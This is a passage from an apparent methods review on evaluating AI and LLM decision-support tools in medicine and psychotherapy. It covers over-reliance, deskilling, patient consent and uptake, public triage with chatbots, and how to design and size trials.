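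The workers had some ability to choose between good and bad advice on prescriptions and on what to tell the patient, but almost none on tests, where more than half of the LLM's recommendations moved the plan away from the physician's. The overall figures look worse than those for prescriptions partly because the workers seldom followed suggestions about history and examination, most of which were good. To ask more questions, a health worker has to go back to the patient, while changing a prescription takes a few clicks.

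Missing information in the workers' notes explained only a small part of the LLM's poor advice. When the researchers replaced the history and examination in each worker's note with the physician's version and ran the LLM again, its recommendations on tests improved somewhat, but it still made more than one recommendation per patient that moved the plan away from the physician's.

The physicians' plans are an imperfect standard. Of 49 patients whose blood tests showed anaemia, the physicians had ordered a test for only 4, and the workers had ordered one for 4 before feedback and 5 after. A recommendation that differed from the physician's plan could therefore have been correct. The physicians also had more information than the workers, which partly explains the high error rates, although it affected a worker's plans before and after feedback equally.

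The health workers knew that someone else would treat the patient, so they may have adopted advice more casually than they would in real care. The design also probably overstates the tool's benefit, since some workers might have improved their plans simply by being asked to look at them again. A third plan, written after a second look but without feedback, would have separated the effect of the feedback from that of the second look.

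Until 25 February, a software fault always showed physicians the unassisted plan first, so the researchers used only later visits for the physicians' ratings. When physicians guessed which plan followed the LLM's feedback, they were right 58% of the time, so the blinding was imperfect. They tended to prefer the plan they believed was assisted, but adjusting for their guesses barely changed the results. The study took place in the dry season, when malaria is uncommon, and the workers said they would normally have referred 77% of these patients to a physician. The results may not carry over to the simpler cases that such workers usually handle themselves, or to other models and prompts.

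### Why written notes can mislead

Abaluck and colleagues also had three academic physicians from Kano review the notes of 59 patients, with two reading each case. These physicians saw the worker's two plans, the on-site physician's notes and the test results, but never met the patients. They found errors in 63% of the unassisted plans, and the rate was about 16 percentage points lower for the assisted plans. The on-site physicians found errors in 93% of the unassisted plans for the same patients, and their rate was about 4 points lower for the assisted plans, a difference that chance could explain. The two groups of physicians barely agreed on which plans risked short-term harm (kappa 0.03 to 0.06) but agreed more on long-term harm (0.28 to 0.32).

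The researchers chose these 59 patients because the on-site physician had rated the unassisted plan as very harmful or had rated the two plans very differently. The percentages therefore don't apply to all patients, but the comparison between the two groups of doctors is still informative.

Much of the disagreement seemed to concern patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The researchers had told the LLM to mention blood pressure only if there were signs of severe heart disease. Even so, a sample reply in the paper starts with blood pressure. The patient had a reading of 163/107 and a painful leg joint, and the plan included naproxen, a painkiller that can raise blood pressure. A plan that treats the blood pressure as well as the joint looks plainly better to someone reading the notes, but a physician who has met the patient may doubt that they will take tablets for a condition they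 can't feel, or may think treatment can wait. The academic physicians could still be right, since they had more training and untreated high blood pressure does its damage years later. The study can't settle this because nobody followed the patients.

More generally, if a health worker never asks about a symptom, it is missing from the note, and a reviewer has no reason to suspect that the diagnosis is wrong. An LLM that comments on the note is missing the same information. Its advice can make the plan fit the recorded symptoms better, so the reviewer may rate the plan higher even if it is no better suited to what is wrong with the patient.

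A tool can also improve clinicians' notes without improving their treatment decisions, which was the biggest doubt about Penda's 2025 study. Suppose clinicians treat 30 of 100 patients wrongly, and the notes for 20 of the other 70 give no reason for the treatment. A reviewer who counts both as errors finds 50. A tool then prompts the clinicians to write down their reasons, and the number of notes without one falls from 20 to 6. The reviewer now finds 36 errors, a 28% reduction, although every patient got the same treatment as before.

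Penda's improvement may still be real despite the Nigerian results, because its clinicians, unlike the workers in Kano, were treating the patients themselves and had coaching in how to respond to the tool. To learn how much of an improvement is real, a service could have a second clinician examine a random sample of patients or give them a relevant test, as Abaluck and colleagues did. Reading notes is much cheaper and is a good way to find dangerous advice, but by itself it provides only weak evidence that care has improved.

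### The Trier therapy recommender

Even with good measurements, it is risky to compare patients whose clinicians followed the advice with patients whose clinicians didn't. *Prospective Evaluation of a Clinical Decision Support System in Psychological Therapy*, by Wolfgang Lutz and colleagues, reports a trial of a recommender called the Trier Treatment Navigator at an outpatient clinic for cognitive behavioural therapy. The researchers randomly gave 335 therapist-patient pairs access to the system and 203 pairs usual care.

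The system first recommended an overall strategy for the early sessions, chosen to suit the patient. During treatment, it warned the therapist if the patient was at risk of doing badly, and offered videos and texts on other things to try.

Patients whose therapists had the feedback did no better on average than the others. However, patients who got the strategy that the system recommended for them improved more early in treatment, by about 0.3 standard deviations. That is twice the average effect of 0.15 that de Jong and colleagues found for older feedback systems. This difference does not by itself show that the recommender works or that therapists just need to follow it.

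The researchers randomised access to the system, but the therapists decided whether to follow its recommendations. Therapists who follow recommendations may be more confident or better organised, and their patients might have done well anyway. A therapist may also drop the recommended strategy because the patient is already struggling, in which case the poor progress caused the departure from the advice, not the reverse.

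This bias can be large. In an invented example, a recommender gives useless advice on 200 patients, half of them easier to treat and half harder. Whatever the therapist does, 60% of the easier patients improve and 30% of the harder ones do. Therapists follow the advice for 80 of the easier patients and 30 of the harder ones. About 52% of patients then improve when therapists follow the advice, compared with 37% when they don't, even though the advice has no effect.

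| Invented example | Advice followed | Advice not followed |
|---|---|---|
| Easier patients improved | 48 of 80 | 12 of 20 |
| Harder patients improved | 9 of 30 | 21 of 70 |
| All patients improved | 57 of 110 (52%) | 33 of 90 (37%) |

Patients whose therapists followed the advice are 15 percentage points more likely to improve, even though the advice had no effect. As with records of past prescriptions, adjustment cannot remove the effect of unrecorded factors, such as a therapist's private sense that a patient won't cooperate. A trial that randomly assigned patients to either the recommended strategy or a different one would test the advice itself.

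The absence of a main effect is also weaker evidence against the feedback than it sounds. With groups of 335 and 203, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.17 standard deviations in either direction, and more if patients of the same therapist tend to have similar outcomes. The trial could therefore easily have missed an effect of 0.15. The 0.3 is about the choice of strategy early in treatment, whereas the missing main effect is about the feedback. The strategy recommendations deserve a proper test, but so far the evidence for them is only suggestive.

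### Over-reliance

Wrong advice can lead clinicians to make worse decisions than they would have made without any. Researchers test this by planting errors in the advice, so that they know when it is wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews the main experiments. In one, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

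The experiment shows that experience gives only partial protection against this, but not how often it happens in practice, because the errors were far more common than in software that hospitals use and no patient depended on the ratings.

A missing warning can mislead people too. Ten NHS breast-screening readers looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. When the software missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 39%, compared with 71% when they read the same cases unaided. This was a small test with an unusually high number of errors, but the same could happen with any tool that flags only some patients. A therapist who gets no flag may assume the client is doing well, when the tool may have missed the problem.

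Training may not stop clinicians from following wrong advice. In a randomised trial, 44 physicians who had each completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases with suggestions from an LLM. The group whose suggestions had serious errors planted in three of the cases showed worse diagnostic reasoning than the group with unaltered suggestions. Every physician had taken the course, so the trial didn't test whether untrained physicians would have done even worse. In another experiment, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from AI.

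Clinicians also ignore good advice. In a trial with 50 physicians and six written cases, those who could use GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians gained little from access to a model that outscored them. GPT-4 is now old, but clinicians may still have trouble knowing when to accept a better model's answer.

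Sánchez suggests that the difference is how easily a clinician can check the output. When software draws a box around a possible polyp during a colonoscopy, the doctor can check it by looking at one spot, and trials have found that such software increases detection. A written diagnosis takes almost as much reasoning to check as to reach, so the clinician has little to judge it by except how convincing it sounds. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the Nigerian results fairly well. The workers could recognise some bad prescriptions, but they couldn't tell whether a patient without a test result needed the test.

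### Loss of skill

Clinicians who depend on a tool may also get worse at working without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before and the three months after its introduction, leaving out the first 100 procedures each centre performed after introducing it.

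The main measure was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without the software, this share fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

When the doctors used the software during the same three months, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 22.4% without it and 28.4% before it was introduced. If the software caused the drop from 28.4% to 22.4%, a trial in which the same doctors work with and without a tool can exaggerate its benefit, because using the tool makes them worse at working without it. The same could happen in a trial of a therapy tool if therapists used it for some clients and not for others.

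However, other things changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, told the UK's Science Media Centre that the heavier workload, rather than the software, could explain the result (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). The new patients may also have differed in ways that the records don't show. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they were highest at the start, which could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before.

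Other doctors have questioned whether the result would be a bad sign even if it were true. In the letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation bias, which is accepting a tool's wrong suggestion, from skill reallocation. In skill reallocation, clinicians practise a task less because a tool does it reliably, and they give their attention to something else. They think reallocation is unsafe only if nobody maintains the skills needed when the tool fails. This seems right in principle, but it requires evidence that clinicians used the freed attention well, which the Polish study didn't measure. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń and colleagues called their own work hypothesis-generating and asked for better trials.

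In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) report their trial in Norway, in which 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI software, while they had it, and after it was removed. They measured how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Found a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before | With software | After removal |
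|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was withdrawn, neither group differed from its starting point by more than chance could explain. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio for finding a polyp after withdrawal of the software was 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That interval excludes the Polish estimate of 0.69 but overlaps the Polish interval, which extends to 0.89, so the two studies don't necessarily contradict each other.

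The studies also measured different things. Researchers tested the Polish doctors without the software while they were still using it on other days, and the Norwegian doctors after they had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss could disappear once doctors stop using the software. That would ease concern about permanent damage, but doctors could still do worse on a day when the system is down. Some of the less experienced doctors also did few procedures in the last phase (one did only 14), and they would probably have improved over two years anyway, which could hide a loss.

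A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025), found no decline either. It followed a single centre for three years, with the software in half of the examination rooms, and compared 2,356 patients in each group. Doctors who already had high detection rates kept improving when they worked without the software, and the others stayed about the same. Henry and East, in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), pointed out that doctors had found more large adenomas and more invasive cancers without the software, and suggested that the software might distract doctors with trivial growths.

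In the *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers reported 31 cancers without the software and 16 with it. They noted that these cancers averaged about 2 cm across, too big for detection software to make much difference, and that the two groups of patients had probably differed in unrecorded ways. Such differences are the likelier explanation, but they also weaken the researchers' own study, because they could have hidden a loss of skill.

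These studies give some reason to worry that clinicians may lose skill while they use a tool, but little evidence that the loss lasts. They all concern spotting growths on a screen, so it is unclear how far they apply to a therapist judging whether a client is getting worse. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend measuring performance with and without the tool separately, and scheduling regular practice with the tool switched off.

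A therapy service could do something similar by continuing to collect practitioners' own forecasts after the silent trial, for a random sample of clients and before the practitioner sees the tool's prediction. The forecasts would show whether practitioners were getting worse at spotting trouble. Together with the final decisions and the clients' outcomes, they would also show when the tool changed a practitioner's mind and whether the change was correct. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop like the one in Poland, from 28.4% to 22.4%, the service would need about 820 cases before the tool arrived and 820 afterwards. A small service would have to pool its data with others or accept that it could detect only a much larger drop.

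## Whether patients accept and use the tool

Many feedback tools depend on patients as well as clinicians. A therapist gets no feedback on a session if the client doesn't want it recorded, and an app can't help someone who never opens it. Patients drop out at several stages, and a service that surveys only current users won't learn when the others dropped out.

| Stage | What to count | Possible reason for losing people |
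|---|---|---|
| Being told | Eligible patients, and how many of them staff told about the tool | The therapist doesn't want to bother a client in crisis |
| Consenting | Patients who said yes, said no or never answered, with their reasons | Worry about who will hear a recording |
| Supplying data | Consenting patients with enough usable data for an output | Skipped questionnaires or poor sound |
| Using the tool | Patients who saw the output, and patients who did something because of it | The message arrives while the patient is at work |
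| Continuing | Patients still using it at fixed dates, and why the others stopped | Boredom, recovery or getting worse |

Each count needs two percentages, one of the patients who reached the previous stage and one of all eligible patients. *The sound of engagement* gives some of these percentages for Talkcast, a tool that makes personalised podcasts for clients to listen to between online therapy sessions. Over five months, nearly half of the therapists made at least one podcast. More than half of the clients who received one opened it, but only 13% of all active clients engaged with one. If engaging meant opening the file, fewer than 26% of clients received a podcast. Most clients therefore had nothing to accept or refuse, and better podcasts would have done little for them. *The sound of engagement* compares the opening rate favourably with how often clients complete therapy homework,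 but opening a file takes much less effort than doing homework.

Satisfaction scores usually leave out people who declined or dropped out early. *Effects of an Artificial Intelligence Platform for Behavioral Interventions* reports a trial of software that analysed therapy sessions. No client withdrew, and satisfaction averaged 4.50 with the software and 4.43 with usual care. But all the clients had agreed to join a trial, so the scores don't show how many people in an ordinary service would accept the software.

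### Willing therapists and reluctant clients

In a British study, therapists came to like a feedback tool, but few of their clients took it up. *The feasibility and acceptability of automated feedback and deliberate practice* (Malins, Figueredo and Saxon, 2026) describes a 10-week training programme for nine therapists. The therapists invited clients to have their sessions recorded, and software used the recordings to predict how well each client would do. The therapists then worked on their individual weak points through deliberate practice, which means repeating a specific skill and getting corrective feedback on it. The programme took 32 hours, equivalent to four to five days of training according to *Deliberate practice training approach could improve effectiveness of psychological therapy*, published by the NIHR, a public funder of health research in England.

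By the end, the therapists found the programme more acceptable and more credible than at the start, and their measured skills had improved. Acceptability and skill each rose by more than two standard deviations, which is very large. Their ratings of its feasibility rose less, and chance could explain the increase. With only nine therapists and no comparison group, these results justify little beyond running a larger study.

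Few clients took up the automated feedback. They had concerns about AI and didn't fully trust the system. The therapists had 10 weeks to get used to the programme, but clients have little experience of it when they are asked to allow recording.

Malins and colleagues also compared the 79 clients whom the therapists saw during the programme with the 97 they had seen in the 10 weeks before it. The share with reliable improvement rose from 58% to 61% for depression and from 65% to 75% for anxiety, but neither change was statistically significant. Because the groups were small, the margin of error on each difference is about 14 percentage points either way, so the programme could have helped a good deal or done nothing. NIHR called the figures early indications of better outcomes, which is a stronger claim than they support. Even a real improvement would be hard to attribute to the software,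 because the therapists also had 32 hours of training and most clients went without the automated feedback.

### Consent, disclosure and opting out

In *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Use in Routine Mental Health Practice Among Australian Clinicians*, clinicians reported that some clients refused to let them use AI in a session because of privacy concerns. Several clinicians were unsure what happens to information typed into an LLM. This is a problem for consent, since clients will ask their clinician about it. Patients interviewed for *Navigating the complexity of AI adoption in psychotherapy* thought it was essential for therapists to understand the technology and less important to understand it themselves.

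Before a client agrees, the therapist should be able to explain what the software records, who can see or hear it, how long the service keeps it and what the prediction will be used for. A client may be happy for the software to analyse a session but unwilling to let the supplier train future models on it, so the service should ask for consent to each separately. A service can test its explanation by phoning 20 clients a week later and asking them to describe the tool in their own words. If half of them think that their therapist listens back to every session, a high consent rate is weak evidence that clients accept the tool.

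Clients who refuse should get the same care, with the same therapist and waiting time, and those who agree should be able to stop later without giving a reason. The service has to decide in advance what happens to the recordings and predictions of someone who stops. An opt-out system, which includes everyone who doesn't object, may be reasonable for software that sorts comments people sent in to improve the service. It is harder to defend for recordings of therapy, because some clients who say nothing will not have understood that they had a choice. Whether consent is opt-in or opt-out, the service should report how many people it told about the tool, how many refused and how many withdrew.

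Disclosure may also change how well the feedback works. Patients who know a machine wrote a message may take it less seriously, or they may be less embarrassed by it. *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* describes a six-arm trial designed to separate the effect of who wrote the feedback from the effect of who patients thought wrote it. The researchers told some participants that their feedback came from a therapist when it came from AI, or the reverse, and offered everyone a full explanation at the end. The Swedish Ethical Review Authority approved the deception. An ordinary service has to tell patients the truth, so it needs to know how well AI feedback works when patients know it comes from AI. A trial in which patients believed a therapist wrote the messages could not measure any loss of trust from disclosure.

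### Selection through consent

Patients who consent often differ from those who don't, so comparing the two groups can mislead in the same way as comparing patients whose therapists did and didn't follow the Trier recommender's advice. In an invented example, a service offers its clients a tool that has no effect on anyone, and 30% of them consent to use it. Of those who consent, 65% improve, compared with 50% of those who don't.

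Across all 100 clients, 54.5% improve (0.30 × 65 + 0.70 × 50). The service could truthfully say that people who used the tool were 10.5 percentage points more likely to improve than its clients in general. Compared with the people who declined, the gap is 15 points. Clients who consent may be more hopeful about therapy or may already trust their therapist. The bias could also be in the opposite direction if the clients who are struggling most are the most eager to try something new.

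Comparing everyone who was offered the tool with everyone who wasn't avoids this problem, and Malins and colleagues did this when they compared all the clients from the two periods. But this comparison makes a real effect look small when few people consent. If the tool in the example raised the consenters' improvement rate from 65% to 75%, the rate across all 100 clients would rise only from 54.5% to 57.5%. Offering the tool would therefore raise the service's improvement rate by 3 points, even though using it would raise a willing client's chance of improving by 10 points.

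Consent also affects accuracy. If the software is trained only on recordings of clients who agreed, nobody knows how well it would work for the rest. A service that later persuades more clients to take part should check the software's accuracy again.

### Comparing uptake between groups

Overall uptake can hide differences between groups. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) reports that 63 of 297 people in a web survey used LLM chatbots for health information. Use fell slightly with age (a correlation of −0.16) and rose with positive attitudes to AI in medicine (0.31). Because the participants came from an online panel, the survey missed people who rarely go online, and the age gap in the whole population is probably wider.

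A service can find where a gap between groups first appears by following each group through the same stages. In this hypothetical example, it offers a session-analysis tool to 1,000 clients.

| Invented example | English is first language | Another first language |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 800 | 200 |
| Told about the tool | 760 | 140 |
| Consented | 380 | 70 |
| Supplied usable recordings | 340 | 40 |
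| Saw any feedback | 272 | 32 |
| Still using it after six weeks | 136 | 16 |

In both groups, half of the people who heard about the tool consented, so a service that compared only consent rates would find no difference. But after six weeks, 17% of the first group and 8% of the second were still using it. The second group lost more people when staff introduced the tool, perhaps because the leaflet was only in English. It also lost more when the software processed the recordings, perhaps because the software couldn't transcribe sessions with an interpreter, a problem that translating the leaflet would not fix.

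The list of eligible patients has to come from the service's own records, because a tool's log leaves out people who never started. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* analysed 116,890 sessions on Symptomate, a public symptom-checking website where users could choose between a questionnaire and an LLM chat. The logs recorded age, sex, symptoms, session length, the recommended level of care and what the user intended to do next. These are useful things to collect, but the study covered only completed sessions and recorded no demographics beyond age and sex, so it can't show whether people abandoned the chat more often if English was their second language.

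Ethnicity is often missing from health records, so a service should report people with no recorded ethnicity as a separate group instead of dropping them. It should also look at combined groups, such as older people who need an interpreter, although these may be too small to support a conclusion. In the example, the 9-percentage-point gap has a margin of error of about 5 points either way.

### When members of the public use an LLM

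A patient who agrees to use a tool may still not get the right answer from it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment whose results Raman and colleagues split into steps. The experiment gave 1,298 adults in the UK up to two of ten written medical scenarios each. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could plausibly explain the symptoms.

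The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or the NHS website. They collected 600 responses in each group. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
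| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used an LLM named a relevant condition in only about a third of their final answers. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of doing so, or about 47%. Participants chose the right course of action about 43% of the time with or without an LLM, and all groups tended to underestimate how serious the problem was.

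Participants often left important details out of what they told the models and, like the health workers in Kano, could barely tell good suggestions from bad ones. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important details, and the participant added more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were right, compared with 39% of the conditions that participants listed in their final answers.

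In two conversations about a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, GPT-4o sent one person to emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. Only the first person had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, a typical sign of such a bleed. Bean and colleagues give this as an example of a model responding inconsistently to similar messages, but its failure to ask the second person about sudden onset, as a good doctor would have, looks like the more serious fault.

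The experiment has limits. Participants were paid £2.25 to read about someone else's symptoms, and someone in real pain knows where it hurts and has more reason to keep asking questions. An answer also counted as correct if any listed condition was right, which favours longer lists, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. This accounts for some of the gap between the models and the people using them, but it doesn't explain why the control group did better than people with an LLM.

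Simulated patients would not have revealed the problem. When Bean and colleagues had an LLM play the patient, it named a relevant condition in 61% of conversations, and its results across the scenarios were unrelated to those of the real participants. Asking people whether they liked the tool would also have been misleading. Participants who used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend LLMs for medical purposes, although they were worse at identifying the condition.

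### Tests of newer models

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and the three models they tested are now old. They expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether users would benefit. No published study seems to have repeated their experiment with 2026 models.

The closest study is a Chinese trial with a listed enrolment of 6,360 adults, which finished in July 2025. According to Syfrah (2025), a website that copies entries from a trial register, each participant read one of 48 scenarios and gave a diagnosis and a level of care. They then looked for information with either a search engine or the Chinese LLM DeepSeek, and answered again. Recording the first answer lets the researchers see whose mind the tool changed and whether the change was for the better. The entry gives no results. According to the entry, the researchers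 exclude anyone who took less than 180 seconds with a search engine or less than 360 seconds with DeepSeek. The stricter limit could remove more careless participants from the DeepSeek group and make DeepSeek look better than it is.

A trial in Lahore that started recruiting in July 2026 is testing a possible remedy. Tundra Space's *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public* (2026) describes a version of GPT-4o that must ask about a person's symptoms before suggesting anything. It then lists possible conditions, how likely each one is and where to seek care. The researchers plan to compare it with standard GPT-4o in 220 people. If it works, redesigning the conversation could help even without a newer model.

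Most other tests of newer models don't involve members of the public. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* used written cases to test a health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and several Claude and Gemini models, partly with messages worded as a patient might write them. In *CARE-Bench* (2026), which covered 11 models, GPT-5.5 recommended more urgent care than necessary 39% of the time. Google's Gemini Pro did so 11% of the time, but recommended care that was not urgent enough 43% of the time.

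*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) studied real users of an assistant that helps people prepare for a doctor's appointment. Google offered the study to 5,960 American adults through its health app and compared two versions of the assistant with a plain chatbot. People who used the assistant were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask, and clinicians rated its conversations as more comprehensive. The study didn't measure whether the appointments went better. It also can't show whether people are better off with a chatbot than without one, because every group had one.

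### Clicks, time spent and micro-randomised trials

Some recommenders address patients directly, suggesting, for example, a breathing exercise or a self-help module on a phone. Developers can easily count how often people open these suggestions and how long they stay in the app, but neither measure shows that patients benefit. A patient may stop using an app because they are recovering and no longer need it, or spend an hour on it because they are lying awake with worry. How often a suggestion is opened also depends on its position, since people are more likely to open whatever is at the top of the list.

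A recommender that learns from clicks can make care worse. People with anxiety often improve by gradually facing what they fear, which is unpleasant. If a soothing video gets twice as many clicks as an exercise in facing a fear, software that ranks items by clicks will show the exercise less and less.

A micro-randomised trial tests whether a prompt changes what people do shortly afterwards. The software randomises each person at every moment when it could send a prompt, rather than just once. For example, a hypothetical app for people with depression suggests short walks. Twice a day for four weeks, it randomly decides, with even odds, whether to send the suggestion to each of 100 users. The phone measures how many minutes each user walks in the next hour, whether or not a prompt arrived. This gives 5,600 randomised decisions, and researchers can compare each person's prompted hours with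 their own unprompted ones.

| Invented example | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts opened | 60% | 58% |
| Minutes walked in the next hour, with a prompt | 9.0 | 6.5 |
| Minutes walked in the next hour, without a prompt | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Effect of the prompt | +3.0 | +0.5 |

People opened almost as many prompts in week 4 as in week 1, but the prompts had nearly stopped working. A developer who tracked only the opening rate would have missed the decline. The analysis has to include every prompt the software sent, opened or not, because people are more likely to open a prompt when they have time for a walk, and leaving out the unopened ones would bring back the selection problem. Before it randomises, the software also has to exclude moments when a prompt would be unsafe or pointless, such as when the person is driving or already walking.

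A prompt may also change only the time of a walk. If someone goes out at three because of a prompt and then skips their usual walk at six, the next-hour measure shows a benefit even though they took no extra walk. Researchers can check for this by randomising whole days to prompts or no prompts and comparing daily totals. Prompts can still affect later days, for example by irritating people or forming a habit. Because everyone in the trial has the app, the trial can't show whether their depression improves more than it would have without it. That would require assigning some people to usual care for the whole period.

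## Designing a trial that can detect an effect on patients

A trial of a tool for clinicians has to keep some patients on usual care while others get the tool, and it is hard to stop the tool from affecting the usual-care group. If the researchers randomise patients, each therapist will have some patients with the tool and some without. A therapist who has read twenty warnings about patients who stopped doing their homework will probably start asking the other patients about homework too. This effect, called contamination, gives the usual-care patients part of the benefit, so the trial underestimates what the tool does.

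### What to randomise

Randomising patients works well for an app that only the patient sees. For most clinicians' tools it is better to randomise clinicians, so that each one has the tool for all their patients or for none. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinical officers at Penda Health's 16 clinics, 52 to work with the tool AI Consult and 51 without it, because nobody could realistically switch between using it and not using it from one patient to the next.

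Some contamination is still possible with this design, because clinicians in the same building talk to each other and a configuration error briefly gave the tool to some of the comparison group. Randomising whole clinics, as Kendrick and colleagues did with general practices, would prevent most of this. But with only 16 clinics, chance could easily put most of the best ones in the same group.

Randomising clinicians across the whole network can also leave some clinics with most of their patients in one group. At Penda's Kawangware clinic, 329 patients in the analysis saw a clinician with the tool and 24 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for this, but a clinic where nearly everyone is in one group adds little information about the tool. Penda avoided most of this problem in its own 2025 study by giving the tool to half the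 clinicians in each clinic.

A service could also switch the tool on in randomly chosen weeks and off in the others. This works only if clinicians behave in the "off" weeks as if they had never had the tool. But they may have learned from it, or come to depend on it and do worse without it.

### Stepped-wedge designs

A service that wants to give a tool to everyone may still be willing to randomize who gets it first. In a stepped-wedge trial, every site starts with usual care, then switches to the tool in random order until all sites have it. The following example has four clinics.

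| Invented example | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | Usual care | Tool | Tool | Tool | Tool |
| Clinic B | Usual care | Usual care | Tool | Tool | Tool |
| Clinic C | Usual care | Usual care | Usual care | Tool | Tool |
| Clinic D | Usual care | Usual care | Usual care | Usual care | Tool |
| Clients who improve, at every clinic | 50% | 52% | 54% | 56% | 58% |

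The tool in this example has no effect. The share of clients who improve rises by two percentage points each period everywhere, perhaps because the service has hired more staff. But if the researchers pool all the periods, 56% of clients improve with the tool and 52% without it, because most of the results with the tool come from later periods.

This is Hemming and Taljaard's main objection in *Reflection on modern methods* (2020), because the stepped wedge creates such a difference, whereas other randomised designs try to remove them. Comparing clinics within the same period avoids the error. In period 3, 54% of clients improve both at the two clinics with the tool and at the two without it. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* calls this the vertical approach, and calls comparing each clinic with its own past the horizontal approach. Many analyses use both,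 with a statistical model that estimates the time trend and usually assumes it is the same at every site. This assumption is risky when the sites are few and very different.

ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI-Based Fidelity Feedback to Enhance CBT* describes a stepped-wedge trial by the University of Pennsylvania and Lyssn, a company whose software scores recorded sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy. They plan to recruit 50 therapists at five community clinics, which will switch from usual care to the software's feedback in random order over about 18 months. Clients will fill in the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 at each session. With only five clinics, an unusually bad year at one could distort the result. Therapists at one clinic will also have tried the software in a pilot before they start the usual-care phase.

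Lyssn's software scores the therapists' skill in both phases, so a therapist could learn to score higher without helping clients more. The clients' questionnaires are therefore the better test of whether clients benefit. The size of effect they can detect depends on recruitment, and the register entry lists the expected number as at least 1,875 clients in one place and 425 participants in another.

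Hemming and Taljaard accept a stepped-wedge design when a service can only introduce the tool gradually, when sites would otherwise refuse to take part, or when there would be no randomised evaluation without it. Otherwise they prefer a parallel trial, in which half of the sites get the tool and the other half can have it at the end if it works. That seems right for most feedback tools, because a supplier can switch software on everywhere at once, although training the staff may take longer. A stepped-wedge trial also gives every site the tool before anyone knows whether it helps.

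### The number of patients

Suppose that 2.0% of patients have a treatment failure under usual care, and the researchers hope that a tool will reduce this to 1.5%. The protocol *Optimizing antibiotic prescribing for acutely ill children in primary care* gives a standard formula for the number of patients in each group. With proportions instead of percentages, it is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

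Here p₁ is the failure rate under usual care and p₂ is the rate with the tool. The 7.85 comes from two conventions. The trial should have only a 5% chance of finding a difference if the tool does nothing, and an 80% chance, called the trial's power, of finding one if the tool works as well as the researchers hope.

For a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, the sum in square brackets is 0.0196 + 0.0148, or 0.0344. The squared difference is 0.005², or 0.000025. Dividing the sum by the squared difference gives 1,375, and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 10,800 patients per group.

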